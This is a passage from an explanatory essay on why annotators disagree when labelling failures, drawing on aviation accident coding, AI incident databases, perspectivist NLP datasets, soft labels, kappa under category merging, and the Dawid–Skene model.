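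Comparing accident reports can also reveal patterns that no single report contains. In the Taiwanese air force accidents, researchers found that poor decisions at the top of the organisation tended to occur with failures of supervision, which in turn tended to occur with preconditions for pilots' errors. Ergai describes a similar analysis of seven industries. Such patterns support Reason's model, but coders who had learned HFACS knew which levels were supposed to be connected, which may have influenced what they recorded.

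Totals can stay fairly accurate despite considerable disagreement because mistakes partly cancel. In Ergai's data, coders labelled about 10% of the plain skill-based errors as decision errors, and about 16% of the decision errors as skill-based. If an airline had 100 skill-based errors and 50 decision errors, coders with those error rates would report 98 and 52, ignoring other mistakes. The totals would be nearly right even though 18 of the labels were wrong. An airline could use them to decide whether to prioritise checklists or training in judgement, but it should not discipline a pilot because of one label.

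This defence fails when the mistakes all go in the same direction. If investigators rarely look above the supervisor, organisational causes will be undercounted every year, however many accidents the analysts add. Comparisons between companies or industries are also risky, because differences in their totals may come from different stop rules.

### AI incidents and the limits of news reports

Coders of AI incidents face the same problems, usually with less evidence. An aviation investigator can examine wreckage and flight recordings, but most people who catalogue AI incidents rely on news articles, court filings and other public documents. One of the main collections is the AI Incident Database, which contained more than 750 incidents in 2024. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident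 Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulties the database's editors faced.

Before anyone assigns a cause, editors have to decide what counts as a single incident, which can be difficult. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended, and some families lost their children to foster care. An editor could record one incident or thousands. If the editors of two databases counted differently, their totals would be very different even if their categories were identical.

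Paeth and colleagues also report on a taxonomy of harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Its designers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and questions to make annotators more consistent. The editors conclude that variation between annotators can be "reduced but not removed", in part because people bring their own cultural and personal experience. This explanation is most plausible for intangible harms, such as damage to a group's rights, which depend on social norms. The editors give no agreement score, so it is unclear how much variation remained or how much of it came from differences in experience.

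Paeth and colleagues think missing information is the larger obstacle to identifying causes. Some facts, such as how a company configured its system, are not public, and others are permanently lost because nobody kept the logs. Saying that an AI system caused a harm also implies that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe. They expect some of this uncertainty to persist even if the law requires companies to report incidents. Better definitions would not help in these cases, because the available facts don't settle what caused the harm.

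### Marking causes as known or potential

One response is to record the doubt along with the label. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) introduced the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy for the AI Incident Database. The annotator labels what the system was for, such as translation, then the technology it used, and then the technical causes of the failure. For each label, she marks the supporting passages in the news reports, adds a written explanation, and states whether the label is "known", meaning nearly certain, or "potential", meaning she considers it more likely than usual but cannot confirm it.

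In the first 41 incidents, annotators marked 51% of the labels as potential rather than known. The share is probably higher for causes, because the 51% also covers the systems' goals, which are nearly always clear from the reports. If all the goals were known, about 60% of the remaining labels were potential. Annotators gave an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, so they did not have to settle on one.

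This design makes disagreements easier to interpret. Suppose two annotators read about a translation system that produced an insulting sentence. One blames biased training data and the other a lack of context, and both mark their labels as potential. They may well agree that either cause is possible. If both had marked their labels as known, at least one of them would probably have misread the report. A plain kappa would be the same in both cases.

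However, the procedure for finding potential causes could also create agreement. When a report lacks technical detail, annotators look up earlier incidents with the same goal and see which technologies and causes their colleagues recorded. This is a reasonable way to use expert knowledge, but if annotators attributed the first few translation failures to biased data, later annotators will be inclined to look for biased data too, and repeated guesses can look like a pattern. Reviewers can at least use the written explanations to check whether a label is based on the incident itself or on earlier ones.

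GMF also covers only technical failures, but the database includes incidents in which the AI worked as intended and a person misused it, for example to make a fake video of a politician. Paeth and colleagues note that the taxonomy need not apply to these. An annotator who applied it anyway would have to invent a technical fault, just as the Who&When annotators had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

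### A test on the responses to incidents

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on the related question of what companies, courts and regulators did after an AI incident. They collected 9,705 incident entries, each represented by one news article. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini extracted the reported actions and sorted them into 32 subcategories, such as restricting a feature, investigating the incident or denying responsibility. Two people then labelled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's labels or each other's. Each entry could have up to five labels.

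| | The two annotators | Model and annotator 1 | Model and annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled κ | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Records with identical labels | 27% | 48% | 55% |

A pooled kappa of 0.76 is "substantial" on the usual scale, but the annotators gave identical sets of labels to barely a quarter of the records. Each record required 32 yes/no decisions, and a single difference made the sets unequal. The annotators agreed on about 95% of all decisions, and in most of those agreements both had left a subcategory unmarked.

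The model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. Popchanovska and colleagues infer that the model's differences from the annotators are within the normal range of human interpretation, and that its labels are therefore suitable for counting responses across thousands of records. The numbers of shared labels suggest a more specific explanation, which is that annotator 2 tended to give more labels. They imply that annotator 1 gave 1,083 labels, the model gave 1,100 and annotator 2 gave 1,265. Annotator 2 chose 96% of the labels that the model gave and added about 200 more. Of the 486 labels that only one of the two annotators gave, 334 came from annotator 2.

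So a good part of the human disagreement seems to be about how readily to add another label, as it may have been for repetition in SymFail. A model that sticks to the more obvious labels will match both a cautious annotator and a generous one fairly well. That agreement does not make the model more accurate than either annotator, and it could score high even if it missed a response that annotator 2 had rightly added.

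The two annotators agreed least on "Conflict of Interest Protections", with a kappa of 0.17. News articles rarely describe a company's internal rules, so this subcategory is probably rare, and a few labels can change its score considerably. If each annotator had applied it to ten of the 300 records, a kappa of 0.17 would mean they had only two records in common. Any count of how often companies adopt such protections would be nearly useless, even though the overall score is good.

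The annotators also worked from GPT-5-mini's list of actions, which was tidier than the news articles. In a separate check of 375 extracted statements, another model judged 13% to be unfaithful to the source. Most of these had dropped a hedge or the name of whoever made the claim. If an article says that a company reportedly plans to withdraw a product but the list says that it will, two annotators can easily agree on a label that the article does not fully support.

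Finally, the people and the model saw only the names of the subcategories, not their definitions, so the scores measure how similarly they understood the names. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this. They did write definitions and rules for borderline cases, but these contain at least one contradiction. The rules put a regulator's fine under legal and regulatory action, not financial remedies, but a worked example gives a $10 million fine from a data protection authority both labels. Annotators who followed the written rules closely could therefore have disagreed about a fine that every news report described the same way.

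## Language datasets that keep annotators' disagreements

Cemri, Luan, Chen and their respective colleagues all tried to resolve disagreement about agent failures, whether by rewriting definitions, appointing a reviewer or talking until everyone agreed. Some researchers who build language datasets keep the disagreement instead, because careful readers may continue to disagree on tasks such as judging what a sentence implies or whether a comment is offensive. Labeling agent failures shares only some of the features that make this approach attractive for those tasks.

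### Sentences that divide their readers

For *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) hired online workers to label sentences from medical texts. The workers chose the relation between two highlighted terms from a list that included "treats", "causes" and "side effect". One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors inject before some scans, to a rare disease in patients with kidney failure. Some workers chose "causes" and others chose "side effect". By definition, a cause is sufficient to produce its effect, while a side effect is a condition that may arise from a drug. Both medical experts and lay workers generally could not tell which of the two a sentence expressed, so Aroyo and Welty concluded that the right label was a matter of opinion.

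This example looks more like a category fault. Aroyo and Welty note that one could regard a side effect as a kind of cause, and merging the two labels would have ended the dispute. A better case is their sentence about the wartime use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus, when antibiotics were in short supply. A reader has to infer that antibiotics treat typhus from the mention of the shortage, which would not otherwise matter. The workers' answers were a mixture of "treats" and "prevents", and sharper definitions of those words would not make the sentence clearer.

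A rule about inferences could still force everyone to give the same answer. Aroyo and Welty object that such rules end up "perfuming the agreement scores" without improving the labels. Guidelines from 2002 for another project told annotators to treat geographical relations as static, so they had to record Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington based on a sentence saying she had gone elsewhere to escape the chaos in Washington.

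Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether readers still disagree when many more of them answer. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After they removed unreliable workers and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each.

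They then set aside ten judgements per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which suits people who are all estimating the same true value with some random error. The second could combine several bell curves, one for each group of people with a different answer. An extra curve that reflected only chance would not help predict the ten judgements set aside, but the extra curves usually did help. For 20% of the pairs, a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. For most pairs, however, there was a consensus around one answer.

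If new annotators split the same way, the disagreement probably doesn't come from random mistakes. But this does not prove that both answers are defensible, because a fifth of readers could share the same misunderstanding. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also deliberately kept their instructions brief, so some groups may have disagreed only about how certain an inference has to be, which a rule could have settled.

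Disagreement increased with more context. In a separate experiment, people judged pairs of words without context, in sentences, or with a whole paragraph as the starting point. The variance of their answers rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort, which could explain some of the increase, but the answers also formed distinct groups more often with sentences and paragraphs than with words alone. Fuller agent traces could likewise give annotators more to interpret.

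*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the labels cannot all be right. Later researchers adopted the term, but it covers unclear texts, uncertain annotators, opposed opinions and questions with several correct answers, which the designer of a failure taxonomy has to treat differently. The annotation form can allow two labels when both are correct, but changing the form will not help when the trace lacks the information needed to label it.

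### Publishing every label, or giving up the single right one

The most modest perspectivist claim is that researchers should publish each annotator's labels, not just the final one. Plank urges them to do so even if only for part of a dataset, and to add details such as how long each label took. Someone who believes that every trace has exactly one correct failure mode can accept this, since outvoted labels are sometimes right, and SymFail's reviewer often decided that they were.

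Some researchers make the much stronger claim that many cases have no single right label. Aroyo and Welty go furthest, writing that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative". Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and argue that the idea of one ground truth rests on a "positivistic fallacy". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results support only a limited version of the stronger claim, because most of their sentence pairs had one generally accepted answer.

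(The literature also uses "weak" and "strong" in another sense. In *data perspectivism*, the approach that *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) introduced under that name, the weak form collects many labels but reduces them to one before training a system. The strong form keeps them all through training and evaluation.)

The stronger claim holds for some questions more than others. Kraus and Kroll place annotation tasks on a scale. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so if annotators disagree, someone has miscounted. Classifying images requires recognising patterns, which guidelines can describe without removing all reasonable doubt. Identifying sexist language depends on the annotator's own beliefs and experience. A single agent trace can raise questions from all along this scale. Annotators can check whether the database returned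 a line about further rows. They have to interpret the trace to decide whether the agent overlooked that line or lost track of it later. Their view on whether the agent should have asked about disputed invoices depends on what they expect of an assistant.

Even when several labels are acceptable, others are wrong. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) give the example of a painting of a bird, which annotators might reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". They want designers to state such limits openly, because otherwise a majority vote would set them without anyone defending them.

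### Soft labels

A conventional "hard" label records only the winning answer. A soft label records how the answers were distributed. Suppose ten engineers label the original invoice trace. Six choose "ignored tool output", three choose "no verification" and one chooses "faulty tool". The hard label is "ignored tool output", and the soft label is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Two automated judges then estimate the probability of each label:

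| | Ignored tool output | No verification | Faulty tool | Manhattan distance | Soft Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
| Judge X | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Judge Y | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.155 |

Both judges give the majority's label the highest probability, so they have the same ordinary accuracy. The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between a judge's probabilities and the engineers' shares, which for X is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) defines the soft Brier score as the sum of the squared differences, which gives large errors more weight. Y does worse on both measures because it is too confident. For a whole dataset, researchers average the scores over all items.

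The organisers of LeWiDi, a recurring competition on learning from disagreement, used to score entries with cross-entropy, another measure of how well predicted probabilities fit the annotators' answers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that they replaced it with Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale. Wasserstein distance penalises mistaking a rating of 1 for a 5 more than mistaking it for a 2. Failure modes have no order, so Manhattan distance suits them better. In a second task, competitors predicted each annotator's answer. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a report on one entry, describes the score for this task as the proportion of wrong predictions.

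Individual answers contain information that a soft label loses. The engineers' 6–3–1 split would give the same soft label whether they had settled views, wavered and would answer differently next week, or mostly thought that two of the labels applied and resented having to pick one.

Estimating a soft label accurately also takes many annotators. Suppose that 60%, 30% and 10% of all engineers would choose the three labels, and a benchmark has only three engineers as annotators. There is a 34% chance that none of them chooses "no verification", the 30% label. A judge that gave the true percentages would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.58 from soft labels based on three engineers, almost the same as Y's distance from the ten engineers. MP-Bench and SymFail both had three annotators per trace. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of answers became stable only with about 15 workers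 per sentence.

Aroyo and Welty also used these patterns to decide how much weight each sentence should get in training and testing. For one sentence, the workers chose "causes" five times, "side effect" four times, "manifestation" three times, "symptom" twice and "associated with" once. The score for each relation is its count divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts, so "causes" scores 5/√55, or about 0.67. The highest score is the sentence's clarity, which would be 1 if everyone had agreed. They gave unclear sentences less weight because they thought a system should not lose many points for a question that people find hard. A benchmark of agent failures could do the same with disputed traces, though a trace may also look unclear because its annotators were careless.

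### Asking annotators to stand by their reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to remove annotation mistakes while keeping legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

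One text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the annotators had to decide whether it followed that they could cost as much as $5. Two chose "neither" because the text gave no maximum, and later stood by that answer. Another chose "contradiction" because the text mentioned cents, not dollars, but rejected this explanation on rereading. Two colleagues still found it reasonable. Under the definition, "contradiction" is an error here, even though half of the annotators accepted it in the second round.

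If each label counts once per sentence pair, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation remained. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only the explanations that the annotators who wrote them still accepted. It reached 0.69 when they kept those that a majority of the other annotators accepted, but this figure means less, because deleting labels that most annotators reject raises agreement almost automatically.

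The 15% could be too low, because annotators who misunderstand a sentence in the same way twice will keep a wrong label. It could also be too high, because others may abandon a defensible label after reading several explanations for a different one. Anonymity removes some of the pressure to conform, but annotators could still see which answer had the most explanations. Having them review their own explanations before seeing anyone else's would help distinguish the labels they reject on their own from those they are persuaded to abandon.

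A vote would have been a poor substitute for this procedure. A hundred crowd workers had previously labelled the same pairs. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of those workers had chosen them, only 35 of the first 100 were errors. Ranking them by how rarely the other annotators had approved the explanations was somewhat better, with 47. In both rankings, more than half of the first 100 labels still had the support of at least one annotator who had explained them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) has since applied a statistical model to the same data to separate the difficulty of the items from lasting differences between annotators.

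### Ambiguity and error in an expert taxonomy

Discourse relations are the links between neighbouring pieces of text, such as reason, contrast or sequence in time. They are a closer parallel to agent failures than VariErr's three labels, because their categories come from a detailed taxonomy written by experts. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) studied passages in which no word such as "because" marks the link. Crowd workers, who were not assumed to know the taxonomy, had labelled each passage by choosing a connecting word to insert, and each word stood for one of 29 relations. Each passage had ten labels, of which an average of 6.3 were different.

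Yung and colleagues looked for the reason behind each of the 300 labels that the same three workers had given to 100 passages. They used a 17-category version of the taxonomy.

| | Share of all labels | Share of disagreeing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matches another worker's label | 35% | |
| The text is ambiguous | 31% | 48% |
| The sentence structure is complex | 10% | 15% |
| Workers differ in noticing subtle cues | 5% | 8% |
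| Annotation error | 11% | 17% |
| Task design | 8% | 12% |

By this count, ambiguity explains nearly half of the disagreement, and error explains about a sixth. In one ambiguous passage, a man lowers a window, and the next sentence says that heavy rain is falling and that he is annoyed at having no umbrella. One worker thought the link was that he opened the window despite the rain. Another thought it was that the two events happened at the same time. The workers had focused on different parts of the second sentence, as A and B focused on different moments in the invoice trace.

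The boundary between error and the other groups is uncertain. In one passage with a complex structure, the second part began with "after", and a worker labelled the relation between the two parts as one of time, although "after" only linked events within the second part. The worker might well withdraw that label if someone pointed this out, which would make it an annotation error. If every label in the groups for complex structure and subtle cues were a mistake of this kind, errors would account for 40% of the disagreement, but this is an upper limit because some of those labels were reasonable.

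Yung and colleagues also made these judgements without consulting the workers, so they may have missed a worker's good reason for a label or found a justification for a guess. Some workers tended to choose "no direct relation" for difficult passages, apparently because they were unsure rather than because they saw no connection. Someone annotating agent failures may pick "other" for the same reason. Yung and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may make it hard to tell error from variation.

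Their experiments with language models also test whether workers have consistent tendencies. If they do, a model given the worker's identity should predict labels better than one that predicts the same label for every worker. With five broad categories, the model given the worker's identity was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for the best alternative. With 17 categories, the figures were 44% and 29%. Workers therefore do have personal tendencies, but these are harder to detect in a taxonomy about as detailed as MAST's or TRAIL's. For the workers who agreed least with the majority, accuracy with 17 categories was only 25%. Some of them may have had unusual views that the model failed to learn, but a consistent minority view should be fairly predictable, so part of their dissent was probably noise.

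Trained failure annotators should make fewer mistakes of this kind than crowd workers, although they read thousands of lines instead of a few sentences. The proportions in the table may therefore be quite different for agent traces, and someone would have to measure them separately.

### Objections to keeping disagreement

A dataset that keeps every label keeps careless mistakes along with considered disagreement. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) warn of a circular argument in which researchers treat disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then cite that subjectivity as a reason to accept the disagreement.

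Fleisig and colleagues reply that there are ways to check annotators without counting dissent against them. Researchers can include items so clear that nobody should disagree about them, set qualification tasks, or repeat items to see whether people agree with themselves, as Ergai did with her HFACS coders. Aroyo and Welty rejected workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and seldom agreed with anyone else, and they report that their measures were over 90% effective at identifying poor workers. Their check is riskier because, if used on agent traces, it could exclude the only engineer who understands the database.

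Some evidence suggests that most disagreement does not come from carelessness. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites research on two datasets in which people compared or rated chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. But judging chatbot answers is largely a matter of taste, so error could explain a much larger share of disagreements over failure labels.

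Another worry is that a few annotators cannot represent a population. US workers on Mechanical Turk, the platform that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used, are younger and more often white than the country as a whole. Publishing their individual labels does not correct this imbalance. Fleisig and colleagues recommend deciding whose views the data should represent, recruiting accordingly, and limiting how many labels each person can contribute. They add that demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. In research on hate speech, people's opinions about whether toxic content is a problem helped greatly to predict their labels, but gender and education did not. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) notes that models given information about annotators often improve by learning individuals' habits rather than patterns shared by a demographic group.

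Critics can also object that many tasks require one decision. Xu and colleagues answer with the example of a court, which issues a single ruling by majority vote but records the dissenting opinions for later cases. A development team could likewise act on the majority's diagnosis and keep the minority's to try if the first repair fails. Often the team can act on both, as in the invoice example, where the agent can learn to fetch further pages and also to check the number of invoices.

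### Roles, purposes and repairs

Researchers who study offensive language have good reason to ask about their annotators' race or age, but engineers' labels for a failed run seem more likely to differ by role. The person who writes the agent's instructions might choose "ignored tool output" for the invoice trace, while the person who approves releases might choose "no verification", because each label names a problem that person can fix. Rasmussen similarly observed that accident investigators tend to stop at a cause they know how to fix.

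The purpose of a label can affect annotators' judgments even when they have the same role. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Aparna Balagopalan and others in which some people decided whether outfits matched a description, and others decided whether the same outfits broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to find a violation than to find the features that amounted to one. Annotators may similarly be less willing to blame an agent when the label will count against the team that built it than when it will only add to a list of possible improvements.

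A failure dataset should therefore record each annotator's role and tell annotators what the labels are for. Recording how familiar they are with the system would also help. Aroyo and Welty's medical experts often marked a relation that the sentence did not state, because they knew it was true. An engineer who knows that the database always splits long results could likewise blame the agent for missing a notice it never received.

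Failure labels differ most from offensiveness labels in that they often imply a repair that engineers can test, as both labels for the invoice trace do. No comparable test can settle whether a remark is offensive. A survey can measure how many people it offends, but two people can accept the result and still disagree about whether to call the remark offensive.

Reruns can settle only some of the disputes about a trace. Suppose fetching the second page corrects the total in nine runs out of ten, while adding a checking step corrects it in only one, because the agent detects the gap but fails to fill it. A's label is then the better guide to repair. If both changes work nine times out of ten, both diagnoses are useful, and more reruns will not show that only one label is correct. Ma and colleagues found failures of this kind, which several different interventions could repair. Reruns help even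 less with the disputed invoices. They can show what happens when the agent asks the user what "unpaid" means, but the accountant and the engineer may still disagree about whether the answer was worth the interruption.

To tell these disputes apart, a team needs each annotator's own explanation, and not a merged summary like those in MP-Bench.

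## How to test whether the annotators or the categories are at fault

Written explanations help with individual disputes, but reading hundreds of them takes a long time. It is quicker to start by counting how often the annotators confuse each pair of labels. Suppose two annotators sort 100 failed runs into categories A, B and C. The rows below are annotator 1's labels and the columns are annotator 2's.

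| Concentrated disagreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 30 |

| Scattered disagreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 20 |

In both tables, the annotators agree on 70 of the 100 traces, and each annotator uses A 35 times, B 35 times and C 30 times. Chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.335, so κ is (0.70 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335) = 0.549 in both.

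The concentrated table suggests that the problem is the boundary between A and B. Both annotators recognise C every time, which would be unlikely if they were careless. When they choose between A and B, they agree on only 40 of 70 traces, little better than chance. Either the two definitions overlap or the traces lack the information needed to tell A from B. In the scattered table, no pair of categories accounts for most of the disagreement. Lapses of attention would be expected to produce this pattern, but a codebook that is vague throughout could also produce it.

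Another check is whether the confusion runs in both directions or one annotator favours a particular label. In *Why2Speak* (2026), two annotators sorted 120 interventions into types such as factual correction and data provision. The paper attributes their low agreement to the taxonomy, since leaving out items marked "none" raised κ only to 0.23. But one annotator chose "synthesis and reframing" 36 times and the other 16 times, so some of the disagreement may come from how readily each person used that label.

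### What happens when two categories merge

If A and B become one category, κ rises to 1.00 in the concentrated table. In the scattered table agreement rises to 80%, but chance agreement rises to 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58, so κ falls to 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.524. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, gives the general condition, which comes from earlier work by Schouten. Merging A and B raises κ only if

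(p_AB + p_BA) / (p_A+ p_+B + p_B+ p_+A) > (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator on the left is the share of traces on which the annotators confuse A with B, and the denominator is the share expected by chance, calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. The right side is the same ratio for all categories together, which equals 1 − κ, here 0.451. The left side is 0.30 / 0.245 = 1.22 in the concentrated table and 0.10 / 0.245 = 0.41 in the scattered one.

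Raw counts of confusions can mislead because annotators often confuse two common labels by chance. In *Beyond the Keyword* (Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues, 2026), two people sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety by function. They confused the leftover category with political concern in 93 posts and with personal emotion in 89. Merging the leftover category with political concern raises κ from 0.378 to 0.403. By the formula above, merging it with personal emotion would lower κ slightly, to 0.376, because both annotators used that label often.

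A rise in κ is weak evidence if a team has tried several mergers. Warrens proves that in any table with three or more categories, apart from trivial exceptions, some merger raises κ and another lowers it. Even in the scattered table, merging A with C raises κ to 0.560. One of his examples compares the occupational status of 3,500 British fathers and sons, so it involves no confusion between categories. Merging the five classes one after another still raises κ from 0.182 to 0.406.

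Merging can also destroy a real distinction. If A is "ignored tool output" and B is "no verification", merging them gives perfect agreement, but a developer can no longer tell from the label which repair to try. Better logs might have allowed the annotators to separate the two.

Merging categories can also fail to address the main confusion. In the first trial by Obaidi and colleagues, 27 of the 37 disagreements about software features were over whether a user was unclear about a feature or had not mentioned one. They merged three kinds of uncertainty into "Feature Confusion", which could have resolved at most the other ten disagreements. They also rewrote the guidelines, but κ was still only 0.41 when three new, trained raters used the merged category.

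A confusion table doesn't show cases where both annotators chose the same wrong label. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed the 511 posts on which their annotators agreed and changed 120 of the labels. Both annotators had put 96 of those 120 posts in the leftover category, and the review moved 57 of the 96 to political concern under the codebook's rule about news reports. A team should therefore reread some of the traces on which its annotators agreed, as well as the disputed ones.

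### Five tests and their predictions

To go beyond the pattern of confusion, a team has to change one condition and see whether the disagreement changes.

| Test | Annotation error | Category fault | Underdetermined case | Difference in perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotator relabels after a delay | Corrects the label | Wavers between the same two labels | Wavers, or repeats a guess | Repeats the label |
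| New annotators use only the written codebook | Few repeat the mistake | Confuse the same categories | Split on the same traces | Split according to their views |
| The same annotators use new definitions | Little change | Confuse the redefined categories less | Little change, unless a rule dictates the answer | May agree on labels but not on the standard |
| Annotators see more evidence | Improve if it shows what they missed | Little change | Agree more if it supplies the missing fact | Little change |
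| A team compares annotators by role | No pattern | No pattern, unless roles read the terms differently | No pattern, unless one role knows more | Roles favour different labels |

**Relabelling** works only if researchers measure consistency within and between annotators in the same way, as Ergai did with her accident coders. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of responses were. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was between 0.33 and 0.61, while every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. These figures don't establish that each annotator had a stable personal standard, because different annotators may also have been within one point of each other most of the time.

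Exact matching can also make an annotator look less consistent than she is. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person repeatedly labelled passages of ancient texts by function. In two of the texts, the starting points of a function matched no more often than they would by chance, but they were often one passage apart. Similarly, someone annotating agent traces could find the same error twice but mark the model call the first time and the tool call the second.

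Annotators who label the same failure the same way each time do not necessarily have a different perspective from other annotators. They may be repeating a misreading or following their own rule where the codebook has none. Asking them to state the rule they used would help distinguish these cases.

Annotators can also change during a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets, mostly in Setswana. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. The main confusion throughout was between "negative" and "neutral", which the researchers attribute partly to indirect political language. But that ambiguity would explain the decline only if later tweets were more ambiguous, and two annotators also began giving longer runs of identical labels. Mixing some early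 tweets into the last batch would have helped show whether the annotators or the tweets had changed.

### New annotators and new definitions

Researchers need several new annotators, because one person's habits can look like a defect in the codebook. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text contained stigma fell to 39% when a new annotator joined. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task, or the other two may have shared a stricter standard that the guidelines did not convey. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches with the same guidelines, depending mainly on who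 annotated them.

An additional annotator who applied the written guidelines to Ibrahim and colleagues' posts matched the final label 75.5% of the time where reviewers had recorded a verified consensus, but only 43.6% of the time where they had settled a dispute. This suggests the disputed posts were hard for newcomers too, although it does not show whether the difficulty came from the posts or the definitions. In the agent study *ATBench*, all three annotators did worst on failure modes, so one weak annotator cannot explain the low scores there.

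Changing the definitions while keeping the same annotators tests the codebook more directly. One panel of models, for example, labelled TRAIL with two vocabularies. The prediction should be specific. If a new rule separates TRAIL's Goal Deviation from Instruction Non-compliance, whose overlap Madvil and colleagues criticised, annotators should confuse those two less often but confuse other categories about as often as before. If agreement improves everywhere, practice is a more likely explanation than the new rule.

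Annotators should also label new traces, as MAST's annotators did. Obaidi and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a matched comparison on new material to measure the effect of their revision. Half of the annotators could start with the old codebook and half with the new one, then swap codebooks for a second set of traces. Even then, higher agreement would show only that the new rule is easier to follow.

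### More evidence and different roles

Extra evidence does not always increase agreement. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) compares labels based on transcripts, on a set of signals about the conversation, and on both. Kappa for the type of failure was 0.62 with transcripts alone, 0.84 with signals alone and 0.77 with both. A compact set of signals may leave less room for interpretation, but that does not make the labels more accurate. For one recurring pattern, "the drift", kappa was about 0.3 in all three conditions, so its definition is more likely to be the problem than the choice of evidence.

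Another risk of reruns is that the agent may fail in a different way. When Luan and colleagues restarted failed runs from the beginning, 68% of the attempts reproduced the original failure. Replaying the recorded steps up to the failure increased this to 81%. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run. An annotator who consulted that replay could have diagnosed a failure that wasn't in the trace she was labelling.

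To test for differences in perspective, a team could have engineers, users and the people who approve releases label the same traces. It would need several people in each group, or it could mistake one person's habits for the view of the whole group. It would also have to give all groups the same background information. People with software or AI experience labelled SymFail, TRAIL and MP-Bench, so these datasets provide little evidence about whether people's roles affect how they label.

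### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model for estimating annotators' error rates when nobody knows the correct answers. It assumes that each case has exactly one true category and that, given that category, annotators make their mistakes independently. Each annotator has a table of probabilities, π_jl, for choosing label l when the true category is j.

The calculation alternates between two steps:

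1. Start with a provisional estimate of each case's true category, such as the shares of votes, and use it to estimate how common each category is and how often each annotator confuses it with the others.
2. Use those rates to estimate each case's true category again. The probability of category j is proportional to how common j is, multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the observed label if j is true.

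Repeating the steps until the estimates settle gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable, which is useful if careless annotators are the problem. But the model cannot show that two categories overlap, because it allows only one correct category for each failure.

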